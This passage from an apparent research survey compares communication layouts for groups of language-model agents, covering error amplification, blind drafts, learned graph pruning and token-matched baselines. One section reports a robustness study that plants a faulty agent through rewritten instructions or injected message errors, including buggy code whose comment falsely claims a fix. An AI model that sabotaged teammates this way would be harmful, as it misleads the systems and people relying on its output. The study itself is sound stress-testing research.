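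The paper's most robust statistical result is that once a single agent completes about 45% of the tasks, adding more agents tends to help little or do harm. The office work in the table is a partial exception, with a small gain for the decentralized group.

This limit also applies to larger groups. *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration*, by Qian and colleagues, proposed that quality follows a logistic curve as agents are added to a graph without loops, rising slowly, then quickly, and then leveling off. Kim and colleagues found a less regular pattern when they varied group size from one to nine. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and worse with nine, while a centralized group of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five.

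### What the error amplification figures measure

Kim and colleagues also report error amplification of 17.2 times for independent agents, 7.8 for decentralized groups, 5.1 for hybrids and 4.4 for centralized groups. These figures use the tokens in execution records to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. They are not failure rates, and the paper gives no formula for the estimate, so they are weaker evidence for a coordinator than they may seem.

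The paper also defines a simpler ratio, the share of tasks that a group fails divided by the share that a single agent fails, and puts it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates on the first four benchmarks in the table imply ratios of 1.18 for independent agents and 1.01 for centralized groups. Centralized groups still do better, but the gap is far smaller than the one between 17.2 and 4.4. The larger figures also did not predict success once the statistical model included the other measures of coordination.

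A short calculation shows that 17.2 cannot be a ratio of failure rates here. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), a theoretical paper, considers n agents that work on separate parts of a task and err independently with probability p. If one wrong part ruins the result, the group fails with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This is never more than n times p, so three independent agents can amplify the failure rate at most threefold.

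Kim and colleagues' counts of different error types are better evidence that coordinators catch errors. Single agents left out information they had already established at rates of 15.8% to 25.2%. The rate was 24.1% for independent agents, 11.2% for decentralized groups and 8.3% for centralized ones. Contradictions were also rarer with a coordinator. Decentralized groups got part of this benefit without a coordinator, since agents that read each other's output can also notice mistakes.

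### Groups with one faulty agent

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent unreliable in each of six existing systems. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made errors that were hard to spot, or inserted errors into its messages. The systems ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and the tasks covered programming, arithmetic, translation and text evaluation.

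| Layout | Systems | Agents | Average drop in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | MAD, AgentVerse | 3 and 4 | 5.5% |
| Flat (agents exchange messages both ways) | Camel, SPP | 2 and 2–5 | 10.5% |
| Linear (a chain) | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | 5 and 3 | 23.7% |

The order was the same for both models and both ways of introducing errors. Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical systems' advantage to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of the same answer. MAD, for example, has two debaters and a judge, so when one debater is faulty, the judge can still read the other's answer. In MetaGPT, the faulty agent was the only engineer writing the code, so no other agent supplied an alternative version.

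The comparison therefore mixes layout with other differences between the systems, such as their prompts and numbers of agents. Having a second agent do the same work may also matter more than hierarchy. One linear and one flat system attempted only programming, where faulty agents reduced performance most, by 22.6% against 4.7% for translation. This could make those two layouts look worse, depending on how the averages weight the tasks. Most importantly, the faulty agent in the hierarchical systems was always a debater or a solver, never the agent that gave the final verdict, so the 5.5% figure measures how well such systems withstand a faulty worker and doesn't cover a faulty judge.

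A smaller test suggests that faulty agents do more damage when they are higher in the hierarchy, since agents that receive bad instructions tend to carry them out. In MetaGPT, the programming score was 26.8 with a faulty coder and 22.0 with a faulty product manager, which hands out the work. In Camel, it was 29.3 with a faulty assistant and 25.3 with a faulty "user" agent, which gives the assistant its instructions.

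Chains became far more robust when Huang and colleagues added two checks. They told every agent in Self-collaboration that it could challenge the messages it received, and they added an inspector that read and corrected all messages. Rewriting one agent's instructions had cut the programming score from 76.2 to 43.3. With both checks, the score was 75.0, recovering 96.4% of the loss. The chain was thus weak largely because no agent had been assigned to object to the others' messages.

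Such checks can fail too. In one example, buggy code included a comment that the bug had been fixed, which could mislead all six systems into accepting the code. An inspector or coordinator should test the work itself, for instance by running the code, and ignore assurances about it.

### The coordinator as a check and as a single point of failure

We can extend the calculation for separate subtasks to show when a coordinator is worth having. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* treats the coordinator as an error detector. Suppose three workers each err 10% of the time. Without a check, the result is wrong 27.1% of the time. If the coordinator catches and corrects 70% of the errors, each worker's effective error rate falls to 3%, and the result is wrong only 8.7% of the time.

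This calculation leaves out the hub's own mistakes. If the hub also spoils a share e of the results that would otherwise be right, the group succeeds with probability (1 − e) × 0.913. That beats the unchecked group's 0.729 as long as e is below about 20%. With six workers, the unchecked group fails more often, so the hub could spoil up to 36% of the good results and the group would still do better with it than without it. A coordinator is thus most useful when the work has many separate parts and a mistake in any one of them can ruin the whole.

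If all the workers answer the same question, a vote can replace the hub, and a vote already tolerates individual errors. A hub is then useful only if it picks the right answer more often than the vote would. It might if it can run a test or follow a proof, but a hub that only summarizes what it has read adds a point of failure and little benefit.

A hub can also spread errors among its workers if messages go both ways. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models an error as an infection that grows at first if

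βρ(A) > δ

Here β is the rate at which an error passes along a connection, δ is the rate at which agents drop it, and ρ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of the table of connections. For seven agents, ρ(A) is 1.8 in a chain, 2 in the tree described above and 2.4 in a star, so agents in a star have to correct errors faster to stop them from spreading. In the paper's experiments, errors soon saturated systems with a hub and built up more slowly in the decentralized system. The formula alone would not predict this, because adding connections raises ρ(A). Errors probably also passed less readily between peers than from a hub. A hub could pass an unusual priority to its workers along the same connections as a wrong number.

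The coordinator may not need the strongest model. Kim and colleagues paired a strong and a weak model from the same company on 100 web research tasks, trying each as coordinator with the other as workers. A weak coordinator with strong workers did slightly better than the reverse for all three companies: 21% against 19% for OpenAI's models, 42% against 37% for Anthropic's, and 23% against 18% for Google's. These gaps could be due to chance with only 100 tasks, but they don't support saving money on the workers. Groups of peers tolerated a weak member much better than groups with a coordinator did. Two copies of GPT-5 and one of the much smaller GPT-5 nano completed 56% of the tasks, and one GPT-5 with two copies of nano completed 51%.

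### Comparing the layouts

If each step depends on the one before, a designer should first try a single agent, which has the whole history in its context. If separate roles are necessary, as when one agent writes code and another tests it, a chain should include an inspector, and every agent should receive the original task along with the latest draft. A coordinator suits work with parts that agents can do at the same time. A tree is necessary only when there are too many workers for one agent to read all their answers. Its supervisors should pass on every different answer they received and how many workers gave it. A layered graph is worth trying for open-ended writing if users can wait and a two-layer version isn't good enough.

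Comparing the final result with a vote on the workers' first answers, as in a debate, can also expose a faulty hub. This works only if the workers answered the same question, and it cannot detect a hub that misled all of them at the start.

The table compares the layouts for seven agents, with a complete graph for reference. The last column uses the copying rule from the chest example, with the wrong agent placed at random.

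| Layout | Turns in sequence | Answers written and read | First answers written independently | Worst agent to lose | Results spoiled by one wrong agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 7 | 7 and 6 | 1 | The last, whose errors nobody checks | 100% |
| Tree (4 workers, 2 supervisors, root) | 3 | 7 and 6 | 4 | The root, then a supervisor | 43% |
| Star (6 workers, hub) | 2 | 7 and 6 | 6 | The hub | 14% |
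| Layered graph (3, 3, 1) | 3 | 7 and 12 | 3 | The last agent | 14% |
| Complete graph, one revision and a vote | 2 | 14 and 42 | 7 | None in particular | 0% |

(If the hub or root first hands out the work, the star needs one more turn and the tree two more.)

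## Delaying contact and changing connections between rounds

A designer can limit contact by having agents communicate in fewer rounds, as well as by removing edges. Suppose six agents work for six rounds. They read 180 messages in total if everyone reads everyone in every round, and 72 on a ring. If they work alone except in the third and sixth rounds, when everyone reads everyone, they read 60. The ring and the delayed schedule involve similar numbers of messages, but agents on the ring are influenced by their neighbours in every round, while agents on the delayed schedule develop their answers alone between exchanges and then see every alternative at once.

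As in the averaging model, delaying contact achieves nothing by itself. It can help only if agents do something useful while alone, such as trying another method or finding an error.

### Blind first drafts

The simplest way to delay contact is a blind first draft, in which every agent answers before reading the other agents' answers. Multi-agent debate includes this step by design. Systems in which agents speak in turn often omit it, so only the first speaker's answer is independent.

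Shen and colleagues compared answering in turn with standard debate, using GPT-4o on six benchmarks of exam questions, mathematics and programming. Agents that answered in turn, each reading all the earlier answers, averaged 82.2%. Agents in a standard debate, which draft their first answers without seeing each other's, averaged 87.5%. The gap was larger on school mathematics, where answering in turn scored 80.1%, debate 91.4% and a single agent 82.3%. Both procedures connect every pair of agents, so the density of connections cannot explain the gap. The blind first drafts may explain much of it, though the procedures also differ in other ways.

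A blind draft requires one extra answer from each agent, without reading the others' answers. It prevents copying, but it does not make agents think of different things. In the grid game, almost all default agents started at the centre without having seen each other's choices, and only an instruction to start at random spread them out.

### Breaks in contact

Agents can also return to working alone after communicating. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, tested this with people in groups of three. Players had 17 rounds of up to 50 seconds each to find the shortest round trip through 25 cities on a map. In some groups, members saw one another's latest routes and their lengths in every round. In others, they saw them only in every third round, starting with the fourth, and in the rest they never did.

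| | Constant contact | Every third round | No contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials in which the group found the shortest route | 33.3% | 48.3% | 44.1% |
| Different routes tried per group | 21.4 | 27.5 | 30.5 |
| Tries that came close to the shortest route | 18.5% | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Share of those close tries that the player then improved | 2.9% | 8.9% | 7.1% |
| Trials with the shortest route found when players could reload their best route | 39.1% | 39.3% | 38.1% |

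(A close try has 22 or 23 of the 25 legs right, in a group that has not yet found the shortest route.)

Players with intermittent contact had routes about as good on average as players with constant contact, and better than players with none. Groups with intermittent contact also found the shortest route more often than groups with constant contact, though that difference is only barely statistically significant. There is much stronger evidence that their best route in each trial was shorter. They found the shortest route slightly more often than groups without contact, but that difference could be due to chance.

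To succeed, a player had to get close to the best route and then keep searching. Players in constant contact often got close but then rarely improved their routes. Multiplying the two middle rows gives the share of all tries that were already close to the best route and that the player then improved. This share was 0.94% with breaks, 0.54% with constant contact and 0.57% with no contact.

Breaks in contact helped even the leading player, who had no better route to copy. A worse route can contain a correct leg that the best route lacks, and the other players' routes contained more of these legs after two rounds apart than under constant contact.

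The last row of the table shows that when players could reload their best earlier route with one click, they tried 20% to 29% fewer different routes, and the advantage of breaks disappeared. An agent whose earlier answer stays in its context is arguably in the same position, because it can easily repeat that answer. To get new attempts during a break, a designer might have to leave the old answer out of the context, or ask for a different method, and store the old answer elsewhere for the next meeting.

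Players also saw the length of every route, so they could recognise an improvement. Bernstein and colleagues do not expect breaks to help on simple problems, or on problems so irregular that part of a good solution is useless in another solution. The experiment doesn't cover debates in which nobody can score an answer.

### Three schedules for generating ideas

When a group is supposed to produce ideas, variety is part of the goal. Chen and colleagues had groups of agents write research proposals on 20 machine-learning topics. For each setting, they ran 50 separate discussions per topic, each producing one proposal, for a total of 1,000. Most runs used DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model.

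Chen and colleagues first varied the size of the group. The average Vendi score, which estimates the number of distinct ideas among the 50 proposals on a topic, rose from 3.09 with three agents to 3.32 with seven. Divided by the number of agents, it fell from 1.03 to 0.47. Most of that fall comes from the division itself, because each discussion yields one proposal however many agents take part. If the score had stayed at 3.09, the figure per agent would still have dropped to 0.44. The fall is therefore weak evidence for Chen and colleagues' interpretation that additional agents increasingly overlap with existing ones. The undivided score is more informative, and it rose by only 7% when the number of agents more than doubled.

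They also compared schedules. In the densest one, agents speak in turn and see the whole conversation. In another, which follows the nominal group technique for human meetings, agents write their first contributions without seeing each other's and then discuss them openly. The last randomly divides the agents into new subgroups each round, and agents see only what their own subgroup writes. A leader then reads the last few rounds and writes the proposal.

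Both alternatives to open discussion increased variety while the agents were still talking. Blind writing produced the most diverse contributions at the start. Subgroups became more diverse midway and had the largest share of critical replies in the second half. Chen and colleagues conclude that dense communication speeds up premature convergence and that protecting agents' independence prevents it.

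Blind writing did not make the finished proposals more diverse than letting all agents see everything. With DeepSeek-V3 agents as senior researchers, the Vendi score within a topic, which measures diversity, was 2.67 with blind writing and 3.13 with full visibility. Full visibility scored higher on all 20 topics. With agents as first-year doctoral students, the scores were nearly equal, at 2.20 and 2.24. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1, they were 2.53 and 2.82. Blind writing scored higher than the paper's standard discussion format with GPT-5.1 (2.53 against 1.66), but lower with DeepSeek-V3's senior researchers (2.67 against 3.09).

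These results are compatible because one concerns variety among the agents in a discussion and the other concerns variety among the outcomes of 50 discussions. Copies of one model that write alone may start from the same few ideas every time, and combining those ideas could lead to similar proposals. An open conversation might move further from them. Whatever the reason, a designer who wants varied outcomes should measure variety across the outcomes rather than within a discussion.

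It is also unclear how much these schedules reduce quality. The overall quality scores, from 7.88 to 8.50 out of 10, compare groups with different personas, not different schedules. Groups of students scored lowest, and experts from different fields scored highest but had much less varied proposals. DeepSeek-V3 both wrote and judged the proposals.

Using different models had a clearer effect than blind writing. With the same student roles, groups combining DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 had a Vendi score of 3.40, compared with 2.76 for three copies of DeepSeek-V3, and scored higher on 19 of the 20 topics.

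### Fixed partners and reshuffled partners

In the averaging model, fixed subgroups preserve disagreement longer than subgroups redrawn at random between rounds. Suppose two subgroups of three have each reached internal agreement, one at an opinion of 0.8 and the other at 0.2. If the subgroups stay fixed, the model predicts that the gap of 0.6 will last until they merge. If a program redraws them at random, nine of the ten possible divisions put two agents from one side with one from the other. The new subgroups then average 0.6 and 0.4, which reduces the gap to 0.2.

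Fixed subgroups therefore preserve local disagreement, while reshuffled ones mix the whole group. Chen and colleagues reshuffled their subgroups, so their results provide little evidence about teams that stay apart until a final merger.

A program can likewise draw a random graph once and keep it, or draw new partners for every round. With six agents that each read two random partners and weight all three opinions equally, redrawing shrinks the typical disagreement to about 42% of its size per round. The disagreement falls below a tenth of its original size in three rounds, while the slowest-shrinking disagreement on a fixed ring takes six. With 12 agents, redrawing takes four rounds and the ring takes 25. Both methods use the same number of messages per round, and redrawing can make a graph that is sparse in every round mix opinions almost as fast as a dense one. Experiments on conventions,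 covered later, measure this effect directly.

Unlike a ring, a fixed random graph can also leave an agent with no readers. If each of six agents picks two others at random to read, there is a 42% chance that at least one agent is not picked. That agent can still vote, but no other agent will read its answer. If the agents pick again in a second round, the chance that an agent goes unread in both rounds is about 4%. A designer who wants a fixed random graph should reject draws that leave an agent unread.

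Giving agents random partners has produced about the same accuracy as connecting them in a ring. In Gou and Liu's experiments, six GPT-3.5 agents averaged 78.9% over three benchmarks with two random partners each and 78.8% on a ring. Both setups used the same number of tokens.

Fixed subgroups are useful when a designer wants two complete alternatives, such as two explanations of a software fault. When the subgroups merge, each should report every answer its members considered and how many initially chose each one, because three agents that have persuaded one another no longer provide three independent opinions. Reshuffling the subgroups between rounds suits a group that needs to pool facts scattered among its agents with few messages.

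### Learning which connections to keep

A program can learn the connections between agents from questions with known answers, instead of drawing those connections at random. *Cut the Crap* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for this called AgentPrune.

1. It gives every possible edge a weight between 0 and 1. Some edges carry messages within a round, where agents speak in turn, and others carry them from one round to the next.
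2. It draws several graphs at random, using the weights as probabilities, and runs the agents on training questions with each graph.
3. It raises the weights of edges that appear in successful graphs.
4. It keeps the edges with the highest weights, deletes the rest, and uses the remaining graph for all later questions.

The third step needs an estimate of how the expected score changes with the weights. For M sampled graphs G_m, the estimate is

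(1/M) Σ_m score(G_m) × ∇ log p(G_m)

where p(G_m) is the probability of drawing that graph and ∇ is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make it more likely. Good graphs pull the weights towards themselves more strongly than bad ones do.

A penalty also favours tables of weights with a low rank, in which most rows are combinations of a few others. For example, if all agents read the same two agents with the same weights, every row is the same and the rank is 1.

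AgentPrune matched the accuracy of the best existing arrangements on MMLU's exam questions for $5.60 instead of $43.70. When Zhang and colleagues added it to two existing systems, AutoGen and GPTSwarm, it cut tokens by 28.1% to 72.8%. They also found that randomly deleting 10% to 30% of the edges in groups of four GPT-3.5 agents raised accuracy by up to 2.83%. That figure is the best of several results and may be partly luck, but it suggests that even random pruning did little harm.

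AgentPrune keeps the same agents in every round. *AgentDropout* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also lets the participants change, so an agent may speak in the first round and stay silent in the second. The method first trains the weights of the edges within each round for accuracy alone. From each round, it then removes the agents whose incoming and outgoing edges have the lowest total weight. Finally, it resets the remaining weights, trains them again with the penalty for complicated tables, and deletes the weakest edges.

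| Average over six benchmarks | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 64.2% | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Several rounds, no pruning | 65.7% | 90.8% | 92.7% |
| AgentPrune | 66.5% | 90.8% | 93.3% |
| AgentDropout | 68.7% | 91.6% | 93.7% |

With the smallest model, AgentDropout scored 3 points higher than the unpruned group, but with the two larger models it scored only about 1 point higher. It also used 21.6% fewer input tokens and 18.4% fewer output tokens than earlier methods. Removing edges mainly reduces input tokens, while silencing an agent reduces output tokens as well.

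Both methods have to learn many weights from little data. Six agents have 30 possible one-way edges within a single round, and AgentDropout learns separate weights for these edges in each round from only a few dozen questions. Many of the learned differences between edges may therefore be noise.

Learning a graph also uses compute, which later savings have to offset. Suppose training takes 40 questions with ten sampled graphs each, and each of these 400 runs uses as much compute as an ordinary debate. If the pruned graph uses 20% less compute per question, it takes 2,000 questions to offset the training. For a few hundred questions, using two random partners from the start would take less compute overall.

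### Drawing a new graph for each question

A fixed graph cannot give a mathematician agent more influence on algebra questions and a historian agent more influence on history questions. *G-Designer* describes a system that draws a new graph for each question. The system converts the agents' roles and the question into lists of numbers and adds the question to the group as an extra node. It then processes these numbers with a graph neural network, starting from a simple standard graph. The network repeatedly updates each node's numbers using those of its neighbours. The system uses the result to draft a connection strength for every pair of agents, then turns these strengths into the final graph. During training, it adjusts the network according to how well the agents answer.

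Shen and colleagues built their method on their finding that sparse graphs contain errors while dense ones spread insights. It uses two graph neural networks. One passes information along a chain, to imitate a group that contains errors, and the other passes it along a complete graph, to imitate one that spreads insights. Each network produces a table M of connection strengths between 0 and 1. A small additional network reads the question and decides how much each table should count:

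M_final = α_dense × M_dense + α_sparse × M_sparse

The two α values sum to 1. Suppose the dense table gives an edge a strength of 0.8 and the sparse table gives it 0.2. If the question leads to α values of 0.7 for the dense table and 0.3 for the sparse one, the final strength is 0.62, and the program includes that edge with 62% probability.

They compared the method with others on the six benchmarks above, using four to six GPT-4o agents and training sets of 40 or 60 questions.

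| Arrangement | When the program sets the graph | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | – | 80.8% |
| Complete graph, agents answer in turn | In advance | 82.2% |
| Self-consistency | – | 83.9% |
| Random graph | In advance | 85.3% |
| Standard debate | In advance | 87.5% |
| AgentPrune | Once, after training | 88.1% |
| AgentDropout | Once, with different agents per round | 88.5% |
| *G-Designer* | For each question | 90.0% |
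| Error-and-insight method | For each question | 91.4% |

Graphs drawn for each question did best. The error-and-insight method used about as many tokens as *G-Designer*. Removing the dense network lowered the average score on three of the benchmarks by 3.6 points, and removing the sparse one lowered it by 1.8. But standard debate, which needs no training, scored within a point of the two pruning methods.

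Shen and colleagues also used MMLU to test how well different graphs limit the spread of errors and pass on insights, and found that pruned graphs did no better than moderately sparse random ones. In the accuracy table, AgentPrune and AgentDropout beat the random graph by about 3 points, but most of that lead comes from the mathematics and programming benchmarks. On MMLU it was only 0.8 and 1.3 points. The methods may therefore learn something useful for some tasks, but comparing a learned graph only with a complete one does not show that the learning helped. A random graph with the same number of edges is a fairer comparison.

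Searching for a new graph for every question can use many tokens. *Learning Transferable Topology Priors for Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration Across Domains* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a generator on graphs that AgentDropout produced. The generator proposes a starting graph, which an existing method then refines. This saved up to 40% of the tokens used while answering questions, a figure that excludes collecting the training graphs.

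### Choosing partners during the debate

A graph drawn before the debate cannot take account of what the agents then say. DySCo, the method of Gou and Liu, chooses each agent's partners again in every round. It scores how useful it would be for agent i to read agent j:

s_ij = αT_j + βc_j + γD_ij + δH_ij − ηL_j

Here T is j's reliability so far, c is j's stated confidence, D is how much i and j disagree, H is how relevant j's role is to i's, and L is the cost of the message. The default weights are 0.30, 0.20, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, in that order.

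Suppose an agent in the chest problem has answered 560 and can read one of two other agents. The first agrees with it, has a reliability of 0.8 and is 90% confident. The second answers 595, has a reliability of 0.6 and is 70% confident. If relevance is 0.5 and cost is 0.2 for both, the first scores 0.475 and the second 0.625. The agent therefore reads the second, which disagrees with it, even though the second is less reliable and less confident.

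Each agent reads critiques from the two other agents with the highest scores. A critique is at most 120 words long and gives the sender's main reason and one possible error in the reader's answer, rather than the sender's whole reasoning. At the end, a vote weights each answer by the reliability and confidence of the agent that gave it.

| How six GPT-3.5 agents choose whom to read | Average accuracy | Tokens per question |
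|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 80.8% | 14,500 |
| Fixed ring | 78.8% | 4,200 |
| Two at random | 78.9% | 4,200 |
| The two most reliable | 80.2% | 4,200 |
| DySCo | 82.7% | 4,400 |

DySCo was more accurate than the complete graph and used less than a third of the tokens. On school mathematics, its accuracy fell from 84.3% to 81.5% without the reliability weights and to 82.1% without the disagreement term, which suggests that looking for reliable opponents helps. Sending full messages instead of short critiques raised accuracy by 0.2 points but used 82% more tokens.

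The ring and the random partners used almost as few tokens as DySCo, so their agents probably exchanged short critiques too. Even so, DySCo's lead of almost 4 points over them may not come only from its choice of partners. Its reliability scores, which a separate checker helps to set, also guide how seriously agents take each message, and they count in the final vote. A designer could first try such scores with random partners to see how much choosing partners adds.

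### Whether stopping at agreement locks in an error

DySCo stops the debate when nearly all the weight is on one answer, or when the leading answer has not changed for two rounds and the agents' confidence has barely risen. On school mathematics, accuracy was 84.3% with or without early stopping, but debates without it used 25% more tokens. A stricter threshold for agreement changed the average over the three benchmarks by only 0.1 points.

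Further rounds rarely correct an error once all agents agree, so stopping at that point rarely makes a correctable error final. Even so, stopping early lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy in the debates described earlier. Two versions can also have the same average accuracy but get different questions right.

The greater danger lies in what happens before the debate stops. DySCo updates an agent's reliability by the rule

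T_new = λT + (1 − λ)(ρV + (1 − ρ)A)

where V is the checker's score for the agent's reasoning and A is its agreement with the current majority. The group therefore treats agreement as evidence of reliability. Suppose four agents answer 560 and two answer 595, all with a reliability of 0.5 and equal confidence. Set λ and ρ to 0.5, and let the checker give everyone 0.5. After one update, the four have a reliability of 0.625 and the two have 0.375. The wrong answer's share of the vote has risen from 67% to 77%, although nobody has changed their mind or offered a new argument.

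At these settings, a perfect checker, which gives the two correct agents 1 and the other four 0, would only cancel the majority's advantage, bringing all six back to exactly 0.5. The disagreement term offers some protection because it still gives the four incorrect agents a reason to read the two correct ones. But agents are also prompted to give more consideration to messages from more reliable agents. Gou and Liu acknowledge that agents that happen to be right early or sound more confident may come to dominate. They suggest that agents sometimes read partners with low scores, and they recommend human review or outside checks where dissent matters.

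A safer version would leave agreement with the majority out of the reliability score and check the answer before stopping. If the task has a test, the program can run it. Otherwise, a new agent, preferably running on a different model, can answer without reading the debate, which requires one more answer instead of another full round. If the new answer or the vote on the first drafts differs from the consensus, the agents can work separately again without seeing their last answers, then discuss the problem once more. None of the experiments above tested this last step, so a designer should compare it with taking more independent answers.

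## Testing whether the graph made the difference

Suppose a designer runs six agents on a ring and then on a complete graph, and the ring scores 3 points higher. The ring may be better, but its agents may also have happened to start with better first answers, or the prompts may have differed in more than the neighbours' messages. Both debates might also do worse than a plain vote that uses the same number of tokens, in which case the choice between the two graphs would hardly matter.

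### A fair test

| Step | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Generate the first answers once and start every graph from them | One graph began with better answers |
| Give every graph the same questions and compare question by question | One graph had easier questions |
| Keep the prompts, length limits, number of rounds and final vote the same | Something other than the reading changed |
| Have the same agents revise without reading anyone | The agents only needed another try |
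| Vote on the first answers, and on as many independent answers as the debate's tokens would pay for | The gain came from voting or from extra computation |
| Replace the peers' messages with messages about other questions | Any extra text would have had the same effect |
| Repeat everything with another model and other wording | The result holds for one model or one prompt only |
| Pick the best graph on some questions and test it on others | The winner was the luckiest of several graphs |

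In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) carried out the first four steps. They had 25 agents spend ten rounds discussing contested questions, such as whether immigration should increase. The agents were connected in a complete graph, a small-world graph (a ring with a few random shortcuts) or a block graph (two dense groups with few links between them). All three discussions started from the same opening statements, as did a solo run in which each agent reread only its own last statement. A separate model scored every statement from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for).

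On the complete graph, the variance of these scores fell by 86% on average. It also fell by 44% among agents that read no others, so reading does not explain the whole drop. The only clear difference between graphs was that variance fell less on the small-world graph (70%) than on the complete graph. Agents read 6 others on the small-world graph and 24 on the complete graph, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of layout from that of density. The block graph suggests that layout may matter too, because its agents read only about 7 others and variance still fell by 82%. However, the difference between the block and small-world graphs narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051).

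Comparing results question by question removes some noise but not all. In the grid game, He and colleagues had every graph and every type of agent search the same 60 landscapes, so no graph was tested on easier ones. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, measured how much the results of two set-ups can differ when they should perform about equally. In 200 paired trials, one set-up won 34, the other won 24, and 142 were ties, a gap of 5 percentage points. By the coin-toss rule used earlier for comparing densities, the standard error is √58/200, or 3.8 points, so chance could easily produce that gap. With one random seed, two of the set-ups had differed by 18 points, but that gap did not recur with a second seed.

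Changing only the graph is harder than it sounds. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) compares five patterns of communication, including none, with the same agents, length limit and final vote. This isolates the effect of reading other agents' messages. But it gives the hub of a star one vote among many, whereas in most real systems the hub writes the result. A designer who plans to let the hub decide should also test that version.

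Telling agents about the graph is a separate change from restricting which messages they receive. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) describes a four-agent game with two versions of each graph. In the explicit version, the prompt tells an agent whose messages it cannot see and asks whether cooperating is safe. In the silent version, the agent receives fewer messages, but the prompt doesn't mention this. If only the explicit version changed the agents' behaviour, the prompt's wording would be a likelier cause than the missing messages.

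### Matching the tokens

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a formula for the number of independent answers that use as many tokens as a debate on a complete graph:

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

Here K agents each answer T times, counting the first answer, and r is the length of one answer divided by the combined length of the prompt and answer. For sparser graphs, K − 1 becomes the number of peers each agent reads. For example, if six agents revise twice, with 600 tokens of fixed text and 250-token answers, r is 250/850, or 0.29. The complete graph then uses as many tokens as 36 independent answers, and the ring as many as 25. The usual baseline, a vote among six answers, is therefore much weaker than the token budget allows. The ring also uses few enough tokens to add ten independent answers and stay within the complete graph's total, so it is worth comparing the two graphs at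 equal token use as well as at equal rounds.

A debate and its baseline do not always have to use the same number of tokens. To show that the debate helps, a designer has to beat a baseline that used at least as many tokens. A baseline that used no more tokens and did at least as well is enough to show that the debate does not help. The vote on the first answers always meets this token limit, because the debate generates those answers too.

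In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B answered 250 exam questions three times each on a complete graph. The debate scored 56.7% using 19,571 tokens per question, while a vote among 16 independent answers scored 58.1% using 13,982. A vote on the debaters' first answers scored within a point of the full debate and would have used 78% fewer tokens. Replacing the peers' messages with text of the same length from other questions lowered accuracy to 55.0%, so the content of the messages added less than 2 points.

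Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, found a similar pattern across 23 small models. Debates among three agents beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three benchmarks that left room for improvement. A vote among nine independent answers erased debate's lead on all three, although the debates used 3.4 times as many tokens in total. These results agree with Choi and colleagues' argument that voting accounts for most of debate's apparent benefit.

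Another comparison that takes little compute is a single agent that works for longer. Bertalanič and Fortuna prompted one copy of Qwen2.5-7B to try several approaches and check its work. On hard exam questions it scored 66.7% with 619 tokens, while the debate scored 60.7% with 17,401. On hard arithmetic it scored only 43.5%, compared with 58.8% for the debate, so this baseline cannot replace the vote.

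The last step in the table matters most for designers who try many graphs. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated a search over 20 graphs, none of which had any real advantage. Testing without accounting for the search produced a false winner 24.6% of the time, compared with 2.0% for a nested procedure, which separates choosing a graph from testing it.

### Changing the model and the wording

The graph that scores best with one model may not score best with another. *Disentangling Topology and Diversity in Multi-Agent LLMs for Multilingual Low-Resource Emotion Detection* (2026) tests two layouts with each of three ways of making agents differ. With Llama agents, the deeper layout scored 2.5 and 1.3 points higher in two of the three conditions, and the wider one scored 0.2 points higher in the third. With Qwen agents, switching from differently prompted agents to differently trained ones raised the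 score by 12 points, more than any change of layout did.

The wording of a prompt can determine whether a graph has a visible effect. Chen and colleagues compared blind writing with full visibility and found that the choice clearly affected variety when the prompt cast the agents as senior researchers, but hardly did when it cast them as doctoral students. Testing only one of these prompts would have led a designer to the wrong conclusion about the other. In the grid game, too, adding one sentence about the first move had a larger effect than any of the eight graphs.

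### Eight models and 73,080 exchanges

Dhayalkar used such observations to make the strongest case so far that topology hardly matters. The October 2026 paper covers eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count roughly measures a model's size. It examines credence, the probability that an agent assigns to a claim. Of the 45 claims, 15 were true, 15 were popular myths, such as that people use only a tenth of their brains, and 15 were unsettled.

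Each prompt was written as if the model had already stated a credence, say 20%. It then gave another participant's estimate, say 80%, and asked for an updated figure. For every claim, Dhayalkar combined seven starting credences with seven peer credences and four wordings. As a control, Dhayalkar also asked the model to reconsider without mentioning a peer. This came to 9,135 measurements per model and 73,080 in all.

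One written answer would be a noisy measurement, so Dhayalkar read the probability p(k) that the model gave to every two-digit answer k from 00 to 99, and took the average:

x = (1/99) Σ_k k · p(k)

A model that gives a probability of 0.6 to "70" and 0.4 to "80" thus has a credence of 74/99, or about 0.75. If x_i is the agent's old credence, x_i′ its new one and x_j the peer's, the weight that the agent effectively gave to the peer is

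λ = (x_i′ − x_i) / (x_j − x_i)

In the example, moving from 20% to 50% gives a weight λ of 0.5. Under the averaging model, λ must lie between 0 and 1. An answer of 90% is outside the range of the two opinions and gives a λ of 1.17, while an answer of 10% is a move away from the peer and gives −0.17.

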